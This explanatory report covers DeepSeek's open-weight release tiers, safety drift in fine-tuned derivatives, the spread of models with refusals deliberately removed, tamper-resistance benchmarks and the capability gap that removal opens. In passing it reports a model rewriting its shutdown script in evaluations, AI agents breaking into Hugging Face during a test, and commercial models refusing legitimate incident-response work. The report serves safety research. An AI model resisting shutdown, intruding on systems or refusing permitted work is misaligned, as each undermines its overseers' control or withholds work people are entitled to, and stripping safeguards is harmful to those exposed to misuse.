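On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for deciding whether to release a model's weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts. DeepSeek repeats its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and allow users to keep their data on their own machines. But it now treats publishing weights and offering a hosted service as separate decisions, and ChinaTechNews notes that a model approved for the service does not automatically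 qualify for release.

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI itself. For each, evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. They must also repeat the tests without DeepSeek's server-side filters, which don't come with the weights.

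Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, had just measured the filters' effect in an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 commissioned by DeepSeek and published on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them. Anyone who tested only the hosted service, which has the filters, would have badly underestimated how often the downloaded model might do this.

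DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and with leading models available only through a hosted service. 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that a model's overall ranking doesn't count. A mediocre model that excels at chemistry could therefore face the strictest rules.

| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
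|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading hosted ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to defined red lines, safeguards, tests without filters, and approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading hosted models | The same analysis must show a documented safety margin, and the committee must approve |

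For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that keep working after release and will consider releasing the model in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek's red lines for open-sourcing models come from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

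The policy leaves a lot to judgement. DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and from teams including safety, legal, policy and product, and can choose to invite outside experts. DeepSeek does require the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release, and each model card must explain why the company decided to publish.

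A model's tier can also change as competitors publish new models. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best open-weight model gets 60 on a cyberattack test, the best hosted model gets 75, and DeepSeek's new model gets 65. That puts DeepSeek's model in L2. If Moonshot then publishes an open-weight model that scores 68, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

There is a reasonable argument for this rule, since a model that scores 65 adds little danger if criminals can already download one that scores 68. But if several companies follow it, each release makes the next one easier to approve, and publicly available capability can keep rising without anyone asking whether the total is too high. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, because its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. How much weight to give the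 cumulative figure is also a matter of judgement.

The tests without filters may also understate the risk, because they leave the refusal training in place and a downloader can remove that too. A model could look safe in DeepSeek's tests mainly because it still refuses harmful requests. The reports on the policy don't mention a requirement to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and then test it again.

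DeepSeek also says that its licences and acceptable-use terms cover the harms named in the policy, as 程 reports. But the MIT licence contains no such terms. DeepSeek could return to a licence like the one it used for V3 and face the same enforcement problems as Meta, or it could apply the terms only to its hosted service.

It isn't clear whether the policy is still in force. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies others had saved. DeepSeek may be correcting the document. Even if it comes back unchanged, the policy is a voluntary promise, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

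## What do adapted models inherit from their base model?

DeepSeek's release policy covers the model that DeepSeek publishes, but many people will use a version that somebody else has adapted. An adapted model usually keeps most of its base model's capabilities, but its safety behaviour is much harder to predict, even when the person who adapted it meant no harm. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose often makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, sometimes makes little difference and occasionally makes it refuse more. This effect, called safety drift, is the main evidence against the inheritance prediction for safeguards.

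### Medical and legal models

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 models. Some were widely used medical and legal models. Others were controlled adaptations of open models, which the researchers studied alongside the originals to attribute changes to the fine-tuning with more confidence. All the fine-tuning was benign, meaning that nobody was trying to weaken the safeguards.

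The researchers used both general safety tests and tests for particular fields. They found large changes but no common direction. A model often improved on some tests and got worse on others, so whether it had become safer depended on the test. Khan and colleagues object to the common practice of testing only the base model, since a good result there is weak evidence about the adapted version a hospital plans to use.

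*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. On average, the medical models had a safety violation rate 3.4 percentage points lower, but only seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts. If medical training made no difference overall, a result at least this extreme would occur about 45% of the time.

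The lack of a significant overall change is compatible with real changes in most of the models, some good and some bad. Some differences between makers were fairly consistent. The UltraMedical models, which come from Llama 3 and 3.1, had fewer violations than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had more. Google's MedGemma got worse in its 4-billion-parameter version and better in its 27-billion-parameter one.

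A clinic also needs more from a model than refusing dangerous requests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The medical version did worse on all six measures, which included coping with contradictory information, ignoring irrelevant details, keeping events in order and treating demographic groups fairly. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but such declines can make a model less safe for patients even if it still refuses dangerous requests as reliably as before.

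### Why the safety tests disagree

Even tests that seem to measure the same thing can give very different results. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical data and gave it two well-known sets of harmful requests. The model refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. A company that ran only HarmBench might well have approved the model, though the AdvBench result would have alarmed it.

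Other tests miss a problem because their prompts cover the wrong subject. Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

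The fall in refusals in the loan case may amount to only two prompts, because the percentages are consistent with a test of just 24. The model was also unfit for lending before anyone fine-tuned it, since it already gave discriminatory reasons two thirds of the time. The lender would have learned this from a fair-lending test of either version, but not from a general safety test.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a similar gap in safety testing across six models and five fine-tuning datasets. After harmless fine-tuning, models still did well on standard safety tests, but they shared information inappropriately with outside tools or carried it from one context into another where it didn't belong.

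*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety tests and found that scores depended on the testing procedure, especially for models fine-tuned for a particular field. The tests measured concrete harms reasonably well, but were much worse at measuring harms that depend on context or contested norms. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up also produced surprisingly different safety results.

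A small difference between a base model and one derivative is therefore weak evidence of drift, but large falls across several models are stronger evidence.

### What happens in controlled experiments

The most systematic measurements of such falls come from SafeTune, a software library that Seth and colleagues built to measure and repair safety drift. They took four safety-trained models and fine-tuned each one separately on up to five kinds of ordinary data, making one pass through the data each time. They used LoRA, a popular, low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They then averaged each fine-tuned model's refusal rates across seven sets of harmful requests.

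The table gives each model's average refusal rate before fine-tuning and the change in percentage points afterwards. The general instructions came from Dolly, a public collection of everyday requests and answers.

| Model | Refused before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
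| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful requests, and the average fall was about 23 percentage points. Fine-tuning on maths reduced refusals only slightly, if at all, while general instructions reduced them a lot in every model, perhaps because such datasets consist almost entirely of requests that somebody has answered helpfully. The results for code are the hardest to explain, because the type of data alone doesn't predict them. Qwen3 4B was practically unaffected, while Llama 3.2 3B went from refusing 78.1% of harmful requests to refusing 13.6%.

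Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but noise alone is very unlikely to produce 15 falls out of 16, several of them above 30 points. The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure, since a model that refuses everything scores well, and a model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give an answer a criminal could use.

Very little data can cause a fall of this size. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) applied its own safety training to versions of Llama 3 until they complied with none of the harmful test requests, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, another public collection of instructions. One version then complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests. Another, which had received much more safety training, still complied with 59.6%. Results were broadly similar with Qwen 2.5 and with the Dolly data.

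The same researchers tested two abilities they had also taught the models, answering science questions and recalling news stories. Both declined after the 100 examples, but much less than the refusals did. This difference would make the MS-DOS analogy work for dangerous abilities but fail for safeguards.

*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports the experiment closest to the retailer's customer-service bot. Researchers fine-tuned chat models with up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real exchanges between customers and a booking service. The models shifted from firmly refusing harmful requests towards complying with them, and they did worst when the exchanges still contained customers' personal details. A company that removes names and addresses to protect its customers may therefore also reduce the damage to the model's refusals, though not enough to preserve them.

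*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* tested Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 after fine-tuning them on harmless data translated into nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings. The result depended on the language of both the fine-tuning data and the test, so a developer who fine-tunes in one language and checks safety in another could easily miss the damage. The models' general ability did not predict the damage either.

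*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* had already reported this problem in 2023 for Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the same Alpaca and Dolly data. Safety fell by different amounts across types of harm, and the researchers suspected that the original safety training had covered some types better than others. The problem also affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it isn't limited to open-weight models, though OpenAI could still apply filters to the fine-tuned copies on its own servers.

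*Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an exception, in which four open-weight models kept their safety training through later training for helpfulness. The researchers trained the models to prefer one response in each pair, rather than to imitate a set of answers, and tested them as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, rather than as chatbots. Either difference might explain the better result.

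### The Japanese audit of public derivatives

Laboratory experiments show what fine-tuning can do, but people who publish derivatives may fine-tune differently. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology tested models that other people had already put on Hugging Face.

They compared derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the official "instruct" versions, which the developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The tests covered general harmful requests, requests for help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. A model that complied with 20% of the harmful requests in a test would score 80 on it. Three AI judges labelled each answer by majority vote.

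The figures below are points lost compared with the instruct version, so a negative number means the derivative did better. In the over-refusal column, a positive number means the derivative refused more harmless requests.

| Llama-3.2-1B models | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model before instruction training | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
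| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Average | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |

The average loss on harmful requests is 4.9 points, and individual models range from 17.5 points worse to 6.2 points better. The worst model is the one Meta started from when it trained the instruct model, not an adaptation of the instruct model, so it never had the refusals it appears to have lost. Han and Takahashi include it because they also wanted to test their repair method on it.

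Without that row, the average loss on harmful requests falls to 3.1 points, and the average for cyberattacks falls from 4.8 points to 0.6. Four of the seven remaining models were less likely to help with cyberattacks than the instruct version.

Aegis-SFT-DPO accounts for most of the remaining loss. Its losses closely resemble those of the original model on three of the four measures, as we would expect if its maker had started from the original rather than the instruct version. If so, it too never had most of the missing refusals. The other six models lost only 1.25 points on average, even though they include the Abliterated model, whose maker had set out to remove its refusals.

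We can't infer how the typical derivative behaves from these numbers, because of how the researchers chose the models. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models, used keywords to narrow these to about 1,300, and had an AI model score how well each one's documentation described its task, method, data and safety. They then read the best-documented entries and picked a few varied models for each base. People who document their work carefully may also fine-tune more carefully, which would make the sample safer than average, but the researchers deliberately included some unsafe models, which has the opposite effect.

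A model's documentation was still a poor guide to its behaviour. Among models with a safety note on their cards, some barely changed and others changed sharply, and the same was true of models without a note.

On harmful requests, derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B scored an average of 0.7 points better than the instruct version. However, there are only four of them, and they have little in common.

| Qwen3-1.7B models | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability |
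|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| hh_harmful | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 |
| Average | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |

The average is flat because of one model, Qwen3-1.7B-FC. The other three lost 5.2 points on harmful requests, slightly more than the full Llama group. Qwen3-1.7B-FC scored 18.5 points better than the instruct version on harmful requests, but it also had the largest increase in refusals of harmless ones. "FC" stands for function calling, which means producing commands for other software. A model trained for that job may refuse many requests that don't fit it, whether or not they are dangerous. If so, its higher score is not a safety improvement for people who want a general assistant.

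The NICT losses are far smaller than SafeTune's, but the two studies use different measures. Even the original Llama model, with no instruction training, scored only 17.5 points below the instruct version in the NICT tests, so those tests could hardly have shown a fall as large as SafeTune's 64.5 points. The makers of public models may also have mixed refusals into their training data, which SafeTune's plain recipe did not do. Ordinary derivatives probably lose some of their refusals on average, by an amount that depends heavily on who made them and how. Both research groups also offer tools for repairing drift, which gives them some reason to emphasise it.

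### Why harmless data can erode refusals

Training a model on booking requests can make it give more harmful answers, though the reason is much less obvious than when the training data is itself harmful. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point, which fine-tuning moves. If the model has a billion weights, the point can move in a billion independent directions. Earlier research suggests that safety behaviour depends on relatively few of them. In one experiment that Springer and colleagues cite, changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

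If fine-tuning moved a model's weights in a random direction, little of the movement would fall along the directions that matter for safety. With d such directions out of n, the expected share, measured by squared distance, is d/n. For 1,000 directions out of a billion, that is one part in a million. Some methods of safe fine-tuning rely on similar reasoning. They identify which directions matter for safety at the start and keep the training away from them.

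According to Springer and colleagues, training that avoids the safety-related directions at first can still curve toward them later, because each update changes the direction of the next.

A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how. Let x make a model better at booking requests, and let s control its refusals. Both start at 0, and any movement of s away from 0 damages the refusals. Suppose that the training rewards the model according to

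x + kxs,

where k is a fixed number. At the start x is 0, so changing s would gain nothing, and training moves only x. Once x has grown, changing s also starts to pay, at a rate of kx. If x grows by about one unit per unit of training time t, then x ≈ t. That makes s grow at a rate of about kt, and after time t it has reached

s ≈ ½kt².

Near its starting point, the damage from moving s behaves like height near the bottom of a bowl. It is roughly ½λs², where λ measures how steep the bowl is. Putting the two formulas together gives

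damage ≈ ½λ(½kt²)² = ⅛λk²t⁴.

The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so someone who tested the model a tenth of the way through would find only one ten-thousandth of the eventual damage and might reasonably conclude that the data was safe. If the training had pushed directly on s from the start, s would have grown in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², which would be easier to notice early.

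Springer and colleagues prove a version of this for models with any number of weights. Their result is a minimum for the damage in the early part of training, and they measure damage by how much less probable the ideal responses become. They make several assumptions:

- The model starts out giving ideal responses to safety-related requests. The researchers say a weaker assumption would do.
- Safety behaviour is highly sensitive to a few directions and hardly sensitive to the rest.
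- Fine-tuning initially moves almost at right angles to the sensitive directions.
- The training task then bends the path towards them. In the toy model, this means that k is not 0.
- Training proceeds smoothly, in very small steps, and stays close to where it began.

The result depends mostly on the fourth assumption. The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only for tasks that bend the path in this way. The theorem gives the speed of the damage once the path bends, but it doesn't identify which tasks bend it. Maths training in the SafeTune experiments did almost no harm, so either it bent the path very little or it stopped before much damage built up.

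The experiments support parts of the theory. A few directions did account for most of the sensitivity. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, from ordinary summaries to openly harmful answers, and all seven made the models more harmful. When they retrained all the weights, datasets that moved the model further along the sensitive directions generally did more damage. One exception was an Alpaca selection that did a lot of damage with little movement along those directions.

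The pattern mostly disappeared with LoRA. This gap matters because many people who fine-tune on a small budget use LoRA, and SafeTune found large falls in refusals with it. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new directions that their measure doesn't capture. They also compared finished models and did not track the damage during training, so the fourth-power rule itself remains untested. Calculating how strongly a real task bends the path still takes too much computation for large models.

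Evidence from the public derivatives is also mixed. Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had turned the internal direction that each model uses for refusals. In the Llama group, similarity to the instruct version ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, where 1 means no change, and was only weakly related to how much worse the model had become. Sushi-Coder kept nearly the same direction but still did much worse on all four measures. Seth and colleagues add that researchers disagree about whether safety has its own set of directions, since some have found that it can't be cleanly separated from other abilities.

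*When Safety Routing Breaks* instead attributes the failure to a fragile mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. That would explain why fine-tuning on 100 examples can ruin the refusals and leave most other abilities intact. The two accounts may be compatible, since the first describes how training moves the weights and this one describes what breaks as a result. Either way, a developer can't protect a model just by checking that the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful.

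### What does carry over

The evidence that derivatives keep dangerous abilities is indirect. Safety tests mostly measure whether a model agrees to help, but a model can agree to write attack code and then write it badly. The best evidence comes from tests of ordinary skills. In a second case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between doctors and patients. Its score on a medical exam stayed the same, while its refusal rate on HarmBench fell by 29.5 points from 87%.

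Every derivative in the NICT audit lost some general ability, by an average of 9.5 points for Llama and 9.2 for Qwen. These are very small models, which may have less room to learn a new task without overwriting something else. Points on a knowledge test also aren't equivalent to points on a safety test. Still, the figures suggest that fine-tuning a small model for one job can make it worse at others, possibly including dangerous ones. There is less reason to expect this of the largest models, which also have the most worrying abilities.

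Each model family also has a recognisable pattern of refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests. In one test set, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests that looked dangerous, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8%. Both complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in that set. Llama models stayed cautious from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and Qwen models stayed permissive from Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5.

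This resemblance is mostly between models that the same company trained, probably with similar methods and goals, so it doesn't establish that outsiders' derivatives inherit the family's attitude. The sample of families and generations was also too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

DeepSeek built one model in the study, R1 7B, from another company's model. It fine-tuned a mathematical version of Qwen 2.5 on answers from the much larger R1. R1 7B complied with 29.7% of the harmful requests, against 0.2% for Qwen's own 7B chat model. DeepSeek had started from a version without the chat model's safety training, so R1 7B had few of those refusals to inherit. A buyer may therefore learn almost nothing about a model's safeguards from an accurate label that says "based on Qwen".

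In the SafeTune figures, the ranking of model families by refusal rate held when fine-tuning caused light drift, but not when it caused heavy drift. Before fine-tuning, the two Llama models refused harmful requests most often, followed by Gemma and then Qwen. The order was the same after maths training. After training on general instructions, Gemma refused the most, at 43.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B had fallen to 33.9%, just below Qwen at 34.4%.

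In the NICT audit, derivatives moved away from their families' usual behavior. Llama derivatives became less likely on average to refuse harmless requests, while all four Qwen derivatives became more likely to. If that pattern holds more widely, fine-tuning makes models from different families more alike.

Adapted models can also inherit weaknesses from their base model. Attacks developed on an open base model can work on its derivatives, somewhat as a virus written for one PC could run on its clones.

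A derivative might inherit faults unrelated to dangerous requests. Companies that sell AI products or security services have reported political censorship and coding faults in Qwen models. These companies ran the tests themselves and may gain customers if people distrust a free competitor, so independent tests of Qwen alongside its derivatives would be more convincing.

Whether such a fault survives fine-tuning probably depends on its cause. If Qwen refuses to discuss a forbidden subject, ordinary fine-tuning may weaken that refusal as it does others. But if Qwen's training data left out an event, or described it only in official terms, a derivative fine-tuned on hotel bookings has no other source for the facts. An insecure coding habit could also persist, because the booking data would not correct it either.

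## How often are safeguards removed on purpose, and with what effect?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but some people remove them on purpose and publish the altered models. These make up well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face, although removal isn't difficult. Researchers who tried it on 21 open-weight models succeeded with all of them, and the altered versions kept most of their general ability.

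### How many altered models are there?

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a Drexel University study, gives the broadest count. It searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, such as "uncensored", and excluded image generators and other models that don't produce text. On 9 September 2025 it found 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts, about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models then on Hugging Face.

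Later counts used narrower definitions. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, May 2026), an NPR report, covers models altered by one popular method. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure for models with any of three labels.

| Date | What the count covers | Number on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models altered by one method | About 600 |
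| September 2025 | Repositories matching any of 18 terms | 8,608 |
| May 2026 | Models altered by the same one method | Over 6,000 |
| July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The first and third rows are comparable and show a tenfold rise. Part of the rise probably comes from people switching methods, since models altered by this method now outnumber those altered in any other way. The method has also become much easier to use. The head of one AI security company told NPR that the job once needed a senior data scientist and now needs a $400 laptop.

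The figure of 8,608 is rough. One of the search terms was "roleplay", which also describes plenty of harmless fiction. More than half of the repositories contain files in a format meant for home computers, and many of these are probably converted copies of altered models already counted. But the search missed private models and those described in other terms.

It also left out image models, which can do a different kind of harm. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on the site. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request.

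People tend to alter the models that others are adapting. Llama models account for about half of the 8,608 repositories, but Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of those created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created afterwards. The share based on Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. The study suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, though a loss of interest in Phi could also explain the decline.

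### What the downloads tell us

By September 2025 people had downloaded the altered models 43.1 million times, not counting 837 repositories with no available figure. The study doesn't give this as a share of all downloads, but for comparison it reports 38.4 million downloads for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of these downloads, and the most downloaded account alone supplied 21.5%. The five-account figure comes from the study's main text. In the abstract, the share is over 60% for "the top 5% of providers", which must be a mistake, because 5% of the accounts would be about 65, and the top 20 alone had 85.8%. Outside the top 20, the average repository had between 1,500 and 2,000 downloads. Most of the large accounts appear to belong to individuals or small groups, not companies.

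Download counts are a poor measure of usage here, as they are for Qwen, because Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user. They also don't show what people wanted the model for.

Evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that several people on X said they had used altered models to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a removal tool to a person planning scam calls. None of these accounts shows that an attack followed.

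In October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, the model that Anthropic had warned about, Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company couldn't identify the models until OpenAI announced that two of its own had done it during a test (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). If someone had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no records to check.

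### How much of their ability altered models keep

The Drexel study also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One unaltered model, a DeepSeek adaptation of Qwen, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. Among the altered models, compliance did not vary consistently with size.

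Some of those requests counted as unsafe only because Chinese rules restrict political speech, and many readers would be glad to see a model answer them. The results for plainly harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, are more worrying. Unaltered models complied with almost none of these, while altered models complied with more than 75%.

Altering a model to remove its safeguards can damage its other abilities, so a model that agrees to everything may still give useless answers. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both compliance with harmful requests and general ability. They tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 models, making 40 attempts for each combination to find the most effective settings. They scored the results from 0 to 1 according to whether a model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.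 They then discarded any version that had lost more than 10% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

The last step excluded some versions that looked very dangerous. One alteration of Qwen3-8B produced a high harmfulness score but cut the model's general score from 59% to 18%, below the roughly 53% needed to count as a success under the 10% rule.

Even with this rule, the worst version of every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. These models started from different scores, and Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before anyone altered it.

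Differences between model families were small and inconsistent. Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious alterations, compared with 0.84 for the version Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions, which suggests the training made it slightly harder to misuse. With Llama 3, the trained versions usually scored a little higher. They refused harmful requests about as often but apparently wrote better answers to them, so training a model to follow instructions can also make an altered copy more useful to criminals.

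Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Most did little better than the normal version. One reduced the worst score by 0.12, but its general score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the normal model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Against a much weaker attack, one defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after some tuning. Such methods may therefore stop careless attempts to remove safeguards but not determined ones.

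The largest of the 21 models had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than models like Kimi K3, although the University of Waterloo's press release about the research, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls all 21 "leading". The researchers also ran a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which proved about as easy to alter.

### Why removal matters more in larger models

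If large and small models are about equally easy to alter, the danger depends on the knowledge the model contains. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), using Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

They used two tests. The first had nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them, but someone who can answer them probably knows things that would help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The second test was a set of openly dangerous requests, and the researchers recorded how many each model complied with. They multiplied the two results:

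effective dangerous capability = share of questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with.

The safety gap is the altered model's result minus the intact model's. Removing the safeguards hardly changed scores on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. Compliance rose from under 5% for most intact models to as much as 95% for altered ones.

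The table shows what this means at the two ends of the Llama range, assuming for simplicity that both intact models comply with 5% of dangerous requests and both altered models with 95%.

| Llama 3 model | Correct answers | Intact result | Altered result | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 2.8% | 52.3% | 49.5 points |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 4.3% | 80.8% | 76.5 points |

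The difference in knowledge is probably greater than the difference in scores, because each question has four possible answers and a model that knows nothing would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, a score of 55% means it knows about 40% of the answers and a score of 85% means it knows about 80%, so the largest model knows about twice as much as the smallest.

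The models' results barely differ when their safeguards are intact, so a developer who tests them only in that state could conclude that the largest is almost as safe as the smallest. DeepSeek's tests without server-side filters would have the same weakness. Refusal training suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it, and each more capable release has more of that knowledge.

These percentages are not a reliable measure of real-world danger. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, and a multiple-choice test measures factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon. RedMonk notes that biological and nuclear weapons involve substantial practical barriers that an attack on software does not. The result therefore seems most relevant to cyberattacks, where a model can both write and run the code.

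Cost also limits who can use the most dangerous altered models. The most common model size in the Drexel study was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a good home graphics card. Most hobbyists could not afford to run an altered Kimi K3, but a criminal group or a government could rent the servers.

A small safety gap can mean that a model's safeguards were weak to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent tests would be welcome. If the figures are right, an attacker would hardly need to alter the model before misusing it.

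### The case for less restricted models

Safety training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. The people most affected are often those whose work involves dangerous subjects. NPR's interviewees mention security researchers and police forces that want to simulate a terrorist attack. The developer of one removal tool argues more broadly that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask.

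The best-known example comes from security work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI models to work out what the intruder had done in the July break-in, using a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log from leaving the company.

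The widely repeated story is true, at least by Hugging Face's own account, but it doesn't support removing safeguards as strongly as people suggest. RedMonk describes the GLM model as unrestricted, but Hugging Face names Z.ai's official release and doesn't mention altering it. A week earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, had called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Hugging Face needed a capable model that refused less often and that it could run itself, not one with its refusals removed. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

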